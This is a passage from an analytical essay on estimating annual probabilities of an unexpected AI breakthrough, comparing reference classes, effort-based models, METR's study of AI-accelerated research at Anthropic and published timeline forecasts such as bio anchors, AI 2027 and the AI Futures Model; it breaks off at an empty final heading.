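Over roughly the same period, METR's time horizon grew from seconds to nearly two hours. This growth doesn't affect the formula's estimate, because Davidson deliberately excluded any measure of how close AI is to AGI. When he published the estimate, he thought this exclusion made the near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems fell far short of AGI. It may now make them too low. Greenblatt considered powerful AI more likely than not by late 2035, which is hard to reconcile with Davidson's 8% by 2036 unless one gives the recent trend a great deal of weight.

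The 1 in 300 also doesn't work as a rate for breakthroughs, because AGI might arrive through the existing trend alone, and a breakthrough might still leave AI short of AGI. When the same method counts successes as well as failures, the probability for the next year is (s + 1)/(1/f + n), where s is the number of successes in n trials. Alexander's six landmarks in 76 years would then give only 1.9%, because a starting value suited to a much harder goal would outweigh the record.

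A forecaster could apply a similar rule to Kokotajlo's event, which has not happened either. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) corrects the problem with the length of trials. It gives a probability of m/(n + m) that an event that has not occurred in n years will occur within the next m years, which is the same formula as Alexander's. If the count starts in 1956, 70 years have passed without a breakthrough that led quickly to superhuman coders, and the probability for the next year is 1.4%. If the count starts with GPT-2 in 2019, seven years have passed, and the probability is 12.5%.

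The later start is partly justified, since no new algorithm could have produced superhuman coders on the computers of 1970. But nobody can say exactly when such a breakthrough became possible. Many estimates would fall between the two results, including Kokotajlo's 8%.

### Jumps in other technologies

Other technologies provide a larger sample than AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examines 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives, ship sizes and chess programs. Its primary authors are Katja Grace, Kokotajlo and two other researchers.

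The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly broke from a well-established trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put message speeds more than 2,000 years ahead of the previous trend, and nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead.

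*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 14 large, robust jumps in 12 of the 38 trends. Ten events caused them, each advancing some measure by more than another century on the old trend would have. Such jumps averaged about 0.001 per trend per year, or 0.1%. Pooling the years of all the trends gives only about 0.02%, because some trends cover thousands of years with little good data.

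AI Impacts selected trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Two of the trends concern AI, and neither contains a jump equal to even ten years of progress. The ratings of the best chess programs rose from 1984 to 2018 without one. AlexNet, the 2012 program that drew wide attention to deep learning, did not produce one in image recognition either, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the default chance of a large jump quite low and finds the arguments for treating AGI differently uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

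#### Why 0.1% is not a rival to 8%

AI Impacts counted much larger events than a breakthrough to superhuman coders, so its evidence favours the commenter's 0.3% over Kokotajlo's 8% less than it first appears to. Jurkovic estimated that in early 2025 superhuman coders were ten doublings of the time horizon away. At one doubling every 207 days, the trend would take 5.7 years to get there, so a breakthrough that got there in two years would be a jump of only 3.7 years. Lifland's estimate requires about sixteen doublings, so the jump would be roughly seven years. Both are below the ten-year threshold for a moderate jump and far below the hundred years behind the 0.1% figure.

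At AI's recent pace, a jump equal to a century of progress would mean more than 170 doublings. Such jumps could happen only once per thousand years even if the kind of breakthrough Kokotajlo describes happens much more often.

The count also depends on the curve the researchers extended. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven jumps of more than ten years if they assume linear or exponential progress, but none if they fit a hyperbolic curve, which allows growth to keep accelerating. Some discoveries changed a trend's slope more than its level. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. The 0.1% figure covers only jumps, so it excludes any breakthrough that steepened a trend without an initial jump.

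#### A less selected sample

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere examined 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of the history of technology. The list's editors probably didn't choose entries with sudden progress in mind, so his sample is less affected by selection for it. Judging each technology mainly from its Wikipedia article, he concluded that 19 had undergone a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big.

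To estimate a yearly rate, he excluded printing, whose jump in 1450 came four centuries before the next one in his sample. For each remaining technology, he measured the time from its start, or from 1750 if it was older, to its first big jump. The eleven waits ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, which gives a rate of about 1% a year.

That 1% applies only to technologies that eventually had a big jump, so it leaves out the years that other technologies went without one. If the other 38 had each gone 150 years without a jump, the total would be 11 jumps in about 6,700 years, or less than 0.2% a year. Sempere made a similar correction by multiplying 1% a year by his guess that about 10% of technologies ever have a large, robust jump, for an overall rate of 0.1% a year.

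For AI, Sempere raised both numbers, to a 30% chance of ever having such a jump and perhaps 2% a year if it does. Multiplying them gives 0.6% for the first year, close to the commenter's figure. Sempere said he had not derived these adjustments in a principled way. He used AI Impacts' standard for a jump, so this rate also refers to a much larger event than Kokotajlo's.

A reply from the AI Impacts side offers a check on Sempere's judgements. AI Impacts had already studied eight of his 50 technologies in more detail. Sempere had marked seven of these as plausible big jumps, but AI Impacts confirmed only three. If the same proportion of his 12 big jumps were confirmed, there would be about five, or 10% of the sample, which matches his own guess.

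Breakthroughs can also look gradual in hindsight. Another commenter argued that with enough archival work, researchers can make almost any development look continuous, because a few specialists were always watching some number rise. The commenter gave the example of large ships, whose design may have progressed gradually in Europe but did not look gradual to the Aztecs. Kokotajlo's event partly avoids this problem because it requires superhuman coders within one to two years, however smooth the progress looks afterwards.

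### Mathematical conjectures

The time mathematicians take to resolve a conjecture offers another comparison, if open theoretical problems in AI resemble open problems in mathematics. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a sample of conjectures that AI Impacts found on Wikipedia in 2014 and checked again in 2020. The group recorded when each conjecture was proposed and when, if ever, it was resolved.

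The analysis used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method in medical statistics. At each age, it compares the number of conjectures resolved with the number still open. The estimate therefore includes the years mathematicians have spent on unsolved conjectures, which an average over solved ones would leave out. Half of the conjectures were still open after about 117 years, which corresponds to a yearly probability of 0.6%, the source of Davidson's 1 in 170.

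The results fit an exponential curve closely, as they would if the rate were constant. A conjecture that had been open for a century was about as likely to be resolved in the next year as a new one. Under Lindy's law, the older conjecture would have a lower chance, so this counts against using the law for problems of this kind. However, the evidence is limited because the sample has few data points from the latter hundred years or so and includes only conjectures that people still remember.

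Memory can bias the estimated rate in either direction. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone has proved it, which would make the estimate too high. But a conjecture may also become famous because it resisted proof for so long, which would make the estimate too low. Bergal names both effects without estimating their size. Davidson considers conjectures the least informative of his four reference classes because he doubts that building AGI is much like settling a conjecture.

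The historical rate may already be out of date, since AI systems now work on unsolved math problems too. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Scientific American reports at least two cases in which an LLM found an original, valid proof for an unsolved Erdős problem with little human input, although LLMs mostly helped mathematicians with these problems by searching the literature.

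These successes don't yet give a new rate. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao says current models are good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones, with "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Without a count of the failures, nobody can calculate the chance of success per attempt. The number of attempts per year is also changing. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who worked with Tao on one such project, said they got results in a day or two that might have taken an expert a few months.

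## Rates that depend on researchers, compute and AI's own research

An average over past decades gives 1970 the same weight as 2026, although far more people now work on AI. The commenter who quoted Kokotajlo's 8%, and doubted it, suggested a model in which the rate follows the amount of research instead of the calendar:

dP/dt = −P · N · c

Here P is the probability that nobody has found the breakthrough by time t, N is research effort, and c is the yield, or the expected number of breakthroughs per unit of effort. Multiplying N by c gives the continuous rate. The commenter took N to be proportional to the number of researchers and to any boost they get from AI. The solution is

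P = e^(−cE)

where E is all the effort since the starting date. Only the total matters, so a thousand researchers working for ten years have the same chance as ten thousand working for one.

In the commenter's example, a company with 1,000 researchers has an 8% chance of a breakthrough each year. Dividing 1,000 by 0.08 gives an average of 12,500 researcher-years per breakthrough, or about 12,000 with the exact continuous rate of 0.083. With an average of 12,500, there is a 50% chance of a breakthrough within about 8,700 researcher-years and a 37% chance that it takes more than 12,500. The commenter nevertheless treated 12,500 as the longest likely wait, and expected the company to reach that total within five or six years of December 2024.

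Growth in effort changes the forecast substantially. Suppose the chance of a breakthrough is 8% in the first year and effort then grows by 30% a year. Total effort over five years is 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 + 2.20 + 2.86 = 9.04 times the first year's effort, so the chance of a breakthrough in that period is 1 − 0.92^9.04, or 53%, compared with 34% if effort stays constant.

| Yearly change in effort | Chance in year 5, if none before | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Median wait |
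|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 10% | 5% | 29% | 42% | 17 years |
| None | 8% | 34% | 57% | 8.3 years |
| Grows 10% | 11% | 40% | 74% | 6.3 years |
| Grows 30% | 21% | 53% | 97% | 4.7 years |

If effort falls by 10% every year, the total never exceeds ten times the first year's effort, which leaves a 43% chance that the breakthrough never comes.

The number of researchers cancels out of this table, so a forecaster who already accepts 8% for the first year needs to know only how fast effort will grow. A forecaster who wants to derive the yield from history also needs the number of researchers.

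### Breakthroughs per researcher-year

Another commenter replied that one can estimate c from the number of AI breakthroughs per person-year so far. The commenter assumed that Kokotajlo had reached 8% this way, although Kokotajlo showed no calculation, and thought 8% seemed low given how many people have joined the field.

Scott Alexander's list of six landmarks since 1950, four of them since 2010, allows a rough test of whether the number of landmarks per unit of research effort has stayed constant. If it has, the landmarks should be spread over time in proportion to effort. If effort had grown by about 7% a year, two thirds of it would have come in the last 16 years, matching the list. Slower growth would suggest that the yield has risen, and faster growth that it has fallen. Six landmarks are too few to settle the matter, but growth in effort alone could explain a recent cluster of breakthroughs,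 even if researchers have not become better at finding them.

A third commenter started from one major conceptual breakthrough per decade at the research levels of 2010 to 2020. The commenter raised that rate for growth in the number of researchers, then lowered it because many newcomers would be less experienced, repeat known work and design weaker experiments. They raised it again because LLMs would help each researcher run more new experiments a month. The commenter thought that if the breakthrough rate gradually improved over five years, the next breakthrough would take 4 to 6 years instead of 8 to 12. That doubles the rate, which raises the annual probability of a breakthrough from about 10% to 18%.

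The estimated rate of breakthroughs depends heavily on how much each additional researcher contributes. Suppose the rate grows as N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ equals 1 if each adds as much as the last. If, for illustration, the field has grown tenfold since the decade with one breakthrough, a λ of 1 implies an average of one breakthrough a year. A λ of 0.5 implies a yearly probability of 27%, and the commenter's doubling corresponds to a λ of only 0.3. The starting rate is also uncertain, because one breakthrough in ten years is compatible with a true average of anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 per decade.

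### Whether ideas get harder to find

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that AI companies used to increase their research staff at a roughly fixed exponential rate and also bought more computing power. Together, these increases kept progress at its usual pace. If ideas had stayed equally easy to find, the same increases should have sped up progress.

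A constant annual rate of breakthroughs can therefore be a reasonable assumption even in a growing field. If effort grows by 30% a year and the yield per unit of effort falls by 23%, the yearly chance stays at 8%. The five-year chance is 44% if the yield falls by only 10% a year, and 29% if it falls by 30%.

Cotra's argument is about what Anthropic calls compute multipliers, improvements that let a model do more with the same amount of computing. Most are refinements of existing methods, and a field can run short of these while a different approach remains unexplored. Dwarkesh Patel also expects the easy algorithmic gains to run out, "at least under the deep learning paradigm".

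The third commenter went further and expected many easy discoveries. The human brain learns from far fewer examples than current AI and uses far less energy, yet evolution found its learning methods by something close to a random walk. A blind search that stops at the first workable answer probably missed many others, and researchers search deliberately. The brain shows that much more efficient learning is possible, but it is weak evidence of how many years researchers need to find such a method, because evolution had an enormous amount of time and nobody knows how rare its success was.

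### Ideas need experiments

The original model leaves computing power out of N because the commenter thought researchers could test new architectures and training methods with little of it, on models the size of GPT-2 or GPT-3, so the scarce inputs are ideas and code. That reasoning fits the transformer, whose advantage appears in small models, but fits reasoning models less well, since their training method would probably have failed on the weaker models of a few years earlier.

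Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, treats labour and computing as partners. Researchers without computing power can't find out which of their ideas work, and computers without researchers have nothing worth running. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 · K^0.45

L is research labour, by people or AI, and K is the computing power available for research and development. If the search for breakthroughs follows the same formula, labour growth of 30% a year with no extra computing power raises effective effort by only about 16% a year. The five-year chance in the earlier example then falls from 53% to 43%. Ten times as much labour would raise effective effort only 3.5-fold.

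Patel argues that the yearly probability of AGI "craters" after 2030 because the computing used to train frontier models can't keep growing at its recent pace. He attributes the past decade's progress to increasing that computing more than fourfold a year. Another five years at that pace would multiply it by about a thousand, and he argues that limits on chip production, electricity and the share of the world economy spent on training rule out such growth beyond this decade. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, just as the easy ones run out.

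Patel's claim about AGI doesn't carry over directly to breakthroughs. Reaching new levels of ability on the trend requires growth in computing, whereas the chance of a discovery depends on how much effort goes into the search that year. Suppose effort grows by 30% a year for four years and then stops growing. The yearly chance of a breakthrough rises from 8% to 21% and stays there if the yield from that effort holds. If the yield instead falls by 10% a year from that point, the chance takes another ten years to return to 8%. A collapse soon after 2030 would require a much faster decline in yield, or cuts in research once investors saw the trend flatten. Slower scaling could raise the rate if Alexander is right that companies turn to untested designs when the current one stalls.

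Greenblatt gave a reason to think the present rate could be high, in reply to a commenter who saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years. He estimated that a training run using about a human lifetime's worth of computation cost roughly $200,000 at the time and would cost about $30,000 five years later. A budget of $10 million would buy 50 such runs at the first price and more than 300 at the second. If AGI becomes possible when researchers can afford many experiments on that scale, the field has only just reached the point where a search could succeed, and the earlier decades without success are weak evidence about the present rate.

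The other commenter asked why one lifetime should be the right comparison, since evolution used vastly more data to design the brain. Greenblatt agreed that forecasters should give some weight to larger amounts of computation, but gave evolution less weight because he considers it extremely inefficient. He thought the argument from cheap computing should not by itself raise the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%. If current progress stalled, he would put that chance at around 20%, or 2.2% a year if spread evenly. That is well above 0.3% and well below 8%, although it refers to AGI and not to a breakthrough that leads to superhuman coders.

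### METR's study of Anthropic

AI now does part of the research itself, so N can grow without more hiring. *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts to measure how much this has sped up Anthropic's research. METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that pace. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

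The clearest public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three whose training finished between July and October 2026. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 gives an earlier estimate of 1.7, which doesn't include the newest models.

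METR also had records of training efficiency, staff numbers, computing use and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 employees. It was confident that faster growth in *training* compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates from the benchmark ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the scores, and that the estimate was 1.4 when it included models from other companies. METR raises the possibility that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, which could explain the 1.4 figure. The index also favours tasks that a computer can grade, where AI tends to improve fastest.

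Outsiders cannot check much of the rest, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the removed details could help other developers move faster. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's researchers also disagreed among themselves. The study is good evidence that progress at Anthropic sped up, but weaker evidence for a factor of two and weaker still for the 80%.

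### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI did double the pace, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. In Cotra's calculation, capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If algorithms supply a share s of normal growth and training compute keeps growing as before, doubling total growth requires algorithmic progress to run 1 + 1/s times as fast. That is three times as fast if s is one half, and two and a half times as fast if s is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate.

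Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing for experiments does not speed up, progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must do four to nine times as much work to make progress two to three times as fast. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster. Cotra therefore estimates that the speed-up needed is now perhaps tenfold.

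Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. This matches Cotra's figure, but the answers came from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence, according to Infobae. Respondents may also have judged their speed on the tasks where AI helps most.

Tadepalli disputes the 80%. A company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but that is separate from the compute researchers use to test ideas. If labour and research compute both rose fourfold, software progress would also rise fourfold in Greenblatt's formula, with labour contributing a factor of 2.1 and compute 1.9. After allowing for such an increase in research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

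Some of this disagreement is about what to credit. If Anthropic bought the extra computing only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was an indirect cause of that part too. The distinction between computing and AI labour still affects a forecast, because a company has to pay for more chips to keep multiplying its experiments, while better AI labour could help produce still better AI labour. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

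### Does faster engineering find new paradigms?

The 8% rate covers discoveries by any developer. If Anthropic did a fifth of the world's search for new methods and doubled its pace while everyone else stayed the same, the yearly chance would rise from 8% to 9.5%. If every developer doubled its pace, the 8% estimate would rise to 15% and the 0.3% estimate to only 0.6%. Raising 0.3% to 8% would take nearly 28 times the effort, so even a large speed-up would leave most of the gap between the two forecasters.

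How much AI speeds up the search for new paradigms, if at all, depends on what limits the search. Suppose AI makes coding and running experiments ten times as fast but doesn't help researchers choose which idea to pursue. If engineering takes 80% of the time needed for a discovery, the search becomes 3.6 times as fast and the 8% annual probability rises to 26%. If engineering takes only 20% of the time, the search becomes 1.2 times as fast and the probability rises to about 10%.

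The evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI has a smaller effect on new ideas than on engineering. Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Discussing reactions to the study, Mowshowitz says the main limit named most often is research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying. People still have better taste than AI, so they still supply the better ideas.

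Faster engineering can partly make up for poor research taste, because a team that tests ten ideas in the time it once needed for one can make more bad guesses and still find a good idea. This works best when a small experiment gives a clear answer. If an idea works only in a large model, someone still has to commit a large training run to it without knowing whether it will succeed. Companies may also assign their AI researchers to refining current models, where progress is easy to measure, and continue to neglect untested designs.

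Forecasters can't tell from a faster benchmark trend alone which kind of research produced it. The pace also rose around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, when a new training method was a more likely cause than AI labour. Epoch AI suggests that its WeirdML measure may have missed that acceleration because developers had not focused their training on such tasks, but the measure also had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Some of Anthropic's recent gain could likewise come from a new method. McCandlish said the company would not disclose exactly what was driving the speed-up, so an outside forecaster can't tell whether a discovery large enough to count as a breakthrough has already happened.

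Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, and they moved their forecasts forward after METR's report. Even in the most aggressive version of their earlier model, the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 was less than 4%. A forecaster who relied on that model would have expected N to grow more slowly than METR's results imply. But a forecaster who uses Kokotajlo's 8% can't simply multiply it by 1.7, because Kokotajlo never said whether the figure already included help from AI.

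## How published timeline models handle breakthroughs

The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo helped build, is one of the most detailed published models of AI timelines, but the post introducing it gives no annual rate of breakthroughs. Davidson's priors use an annual rate for the arrival of AGI itself rather than for breakthroughs. Most other forecasters allow for surprises by giving the trend a wide range of possible values or by adjusting the result afterwards.

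### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, released her biological anchors model in 2020 with a post called *Draft report on AI timelines*. The model forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It compares the computation needed to train such a system with the computation a developer could afford in each year.

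Nobody knew how much computation training would take, so Cotra based her estimates on biology. Epoch AI describes six of these biological "anchors" and the weight she gave each.

| Basis of the estimate | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime of learning | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
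| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | not specified | 10% |

The last row is an allowance for the unknown, but it can only make the forecast date of transformative AI later. Cotra set aside no weight for a method that needs less computation than every anchor. Lifland and Jurkovic's allowance for unknown unknowns has the same bias.

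The evolution anchor comes closest to quantifying how difficult a breakthrough would be, because it estimates how much computation it would take to find a good design by brute-force search. One reviewer objected that nobody knows how to define a set of designs that is small enough to search but still contains a good enough one.

In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra distinguished steady algorithmic improvement from breakthroughs that make training a transformative model "broadly feasible" when it had been impossible or astronomically expensive. All the numbers she then gave were for steady improvement. For image recognition, the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with a halving every two to three and a half years. She also capped the total gain at a factor of 100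 for the lifetime anchor and 100,000 for the evolution anchor.

Cotra returns to breakthroughs only in her comments on the model's results. The model gives an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She thought the early figures were too high because of unforeseen obstacles. She thought the later ones were too low because researchers would probably have found other routes to transformative AI by then. She therefore expected unknown methods to matter mainly in later decades, whereas Kokotajlo's 8% a year applies from the start.

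Suppose a forecaster in 2020 had a median date of 2052 for transformative AI. Adding an independent 8% chance each year of a breakthrough that led to transformative AI two years later would have moved the median to about 2030. With a 0.3% chance each year, the median would have been only about three years earlier than 2052.

#### How the forecast has fared

Most forecasters now expect AGI well before Cotra's date in the 2050s, but her treatment of breakthroughs doesn't seem to explain the difference. She and Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year, according to John Crox's analysis of Epoch AI data. The largest error was in steady algorithmic progress, which multiplied efficiency by about 3 a year instead of the assumed 1.3. With the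 corrected figures, Davidson's version of the model gives a date of 2030.

Over five years, 10.7-fold annual growth produces a total about 230 times larger than 3.6-fold annual growth does. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of 352 for switching from LSTMs to transformers at 2023 budgets. A wrong estimate of steady progress can therefore distort a forecast about as much as leaving out a breakthrough of that size.

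Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, criticised the model for leaving out new paradigms. He argued that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s to reach AGI, researchers would look for something better and probably find it first. Astral Codex Ten finds that no shift on the scale he had in mind had happened by early 2026, and that deep learning progressed faster than Cotra expected. Yudkowsky's conclusion that AGI would come before 2050 still looks sound, because either a new paradigm or faster progress in deep learning would be enough.

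Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the more practical criticism that Cotra's model was too confident because it used single values for quantities such as the speed of algorithmic progress. It gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as forecasters now typically expect. Wider ranges would have raised that chance without any separate allowance for breakthroughs.

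### Wide ranges in the AI 2027 forecast

Lifland and Jurkovic used wide ranges in their 2025 forecast of superhuman coders, which accompanied the scenario *AI 2027*. Their simpler method extends METR's time horizon in thousands of simulated futures. The starting doubling time varies across simulations, with a median of 4.5 months and an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time then stays constant, a 45% chance that it shrinks by 10% with each doubling, and a 10% chance that it grows by 10% with each doubling.

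Jurkovic's median estimate was that superhuman coders were ten doublings away. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all ten take 45 months at a constant pace, 29 months if each is shorter than the last, and 72 months if each is longer. At a constant 2.5 months per doubling, they take 25 months. That pace is close to what Kokotajlo's breakthrough would need, so the fastest simulations resemble futures in which a breakthrough happens.

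But those simulations are fast from their start in March 2025, while a breakthrough could come in any year. If the horizon keeps doubling every 4.5 months for a year or two, the forecaster can rule out most of the very fast simulations, but learns much less about whether someone will discover a new method the following year. A wide range therefore becomes a poor substitute for an annual rate as time passes, unless the forecaster also lets the trend change later.

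Lifland's May 2025 revision lets the trend change partway through a simulation. The chance that doublings start getting shorter now rises as the horizon grows, instead of being settled at the start. This is the closest the forecast comes to a breakthrough rate, but the chance depends on the horizon rather than the calendar. It rises because Lifland thinks a system able to do month-long tasks needs few new skills to do two-month ones, not because he expects a discovery.

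The whole revision delayed his median by 18 months for the simpler method and 15 months for the other. Letting the trend change later contributed little, on its own delaying the first median by five months and bringing the second forward by one. Better modelling of diminishing returns to research contributed more, delaying the medians by 13 and 8 months.

As a last step, the forecasters adjusted their results for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. Lifland's median became 2030 and Jurkovic's 2028. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033. They allowed 14.7 months of delay for unknown unknowns, compared with Lifland's 5.5.

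### The breakthrough in the scenario

The AI 2027 scenario includes a breakthrough, the leading company's adoption of neuralese in March 2027, but the timelines forecast has no corresponding step. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland says that the forecast mostly set out the authors' reasoning and was never fully worked into the scenario. The authors wrote it late, and moving the scenario's dates would have taken a lot of work.

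In the story, AI makes software research 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and comes close to automating all coding in early 2027, when neuralese arrives. The breakthrough therefore comes while AI is already speeding up research, unlike an unexpected discovery that interrupts a slow trend.

Lifland also describes a problem with choosing the most likely event at every step of a scenario. If something drastic has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer using this method will always leave it out. Yet the chance that it happens within a year is 1 − 0.97^12, or about 31%. Over the two and a half years from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, the chance is about 60%, so the scenario would omit something that probably would have happened. Lifland thought AI 2027 should perhaps have included more such events, even though critics could then point out that each one was unlikely.

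The 3% is an illustration, not his estimate for breakthroughs. Kokotajlo's 8% a year is about 0.7% a month, or 19% over the same two and a half years, so the most likely single scenario still contains no breakthrough. A reader can't infer a breakthrough rate from one scenario, whether or not it includes a breakthrough.

If a model's published forecast is a single run with every input set to its median, that forecast leaves out any event with less than a 50% chance. Running many simulations solves this only for events that the model includes.

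### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and others replaced the 2025 forecast with the AI Futures Model that December. It predicts when an *automated coder* will be able to replace a leading company's entire coding staff, and then when a *superhuman AI researcher* will make the company's human researchers unnecessary too. These milestones are similar but not identical to a superhuman coder, and the second also requires research taste.

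METR's time horizon still sets the target, but the horizon now grows with effective compute instead of calendar time. It therefore grows more slowly if companies can't buy chips as quickly, and faster if AI speeds up research. A breakthrough could be represented in this design as a sudden gain in training efficiency or as a faster rise in the horizon for each increase in effective compute, but the model treats both as gradual processes.

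The models' assumptions about the shape of the trend affect their forecasts more than many breakthrough rates would. Lifland told AXRP that he puts a 90% probability on each doubling of the time horizon needing less additional effective compute than the one before, up from 45% in the first model. In AI Futures Project's December post, Kokotajlo reports that assuming each doubling needs the same amount would delay his median for an automated coder by five years, to 2034. If he also used the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, his median would be 2030.

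Changes to the model also mattered. With median inputs, the new model predicted superhuman coders in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the old one. About two years of that difference came from expecting AI to speed up research less before that milestone, and another year came from accounting for the computing power that experiments need. Whether forecasters add 8% or 0.3% a year for unforeseen breakthroughs may have a smaller effect than these changes.

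A footnote in the post, inspired by Lindy's law, suggests trusting a trend to continue for about as long as it already has. METR's trend was nearly seven years old at the time. Under the version of the law that Alexander uses, this implies a 13% chance of a break within the next year and an even chance by late 2032. These figures cover slowdowns as well as accelerations, so they can't replace a breakthrough rate. The post includes the rule only as a warning, and its simulations still run into the 2050s.

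#### What the authors changed by judgement

Lifland moved his median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He had also added time to the previous model's result to allow for unknown problems, and in December he was glad he had.

Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution in both directions. His final forecast had a 9% chance of very rapid change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. Unforeseen breakthroughs could account for some of the probability he added to the early dates, but he doesn't say how much, and he also mentions his intuition and private information.

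He expects paradigm shifts, such as human-level continual learning, to come soon after automation has greatly accelerated research. In his main forecast, a new paradigm is therefore largely a result of automated research, although it could also come first and cause that automation.

#### The August 2026 update

By August 2026, the authors had found two more ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extended the growth of AI companies' revenue and of *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, meaning that programmers worked twice as fast, and thought an automated coder would mean an uplift of about 20. If the gain above 1 doubles every five months, the time needed is

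5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. The time horizon, coding uplift and revenue all led to similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But a discovery that nobody expects is missing from each of these trends, so their agreement says little about the chance of one.

The final forecasts also included judgement. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding an independent 8% annual chance of a breakthrough, with a one-year delay before it produces an automated coder.

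| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Chance by the original median, with breakthroughs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 51% |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 56% |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 59% |

Even the breakthrough rate Kokotajlo once suggested hardly changes his own forecast, because only a discovery in roughly the first three months could have an effect by his median date. Lifland's median date allows nearly two and a half years for such a discovery, so the same rate adds nine percentage points to his forecast.

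### The November 2026 update

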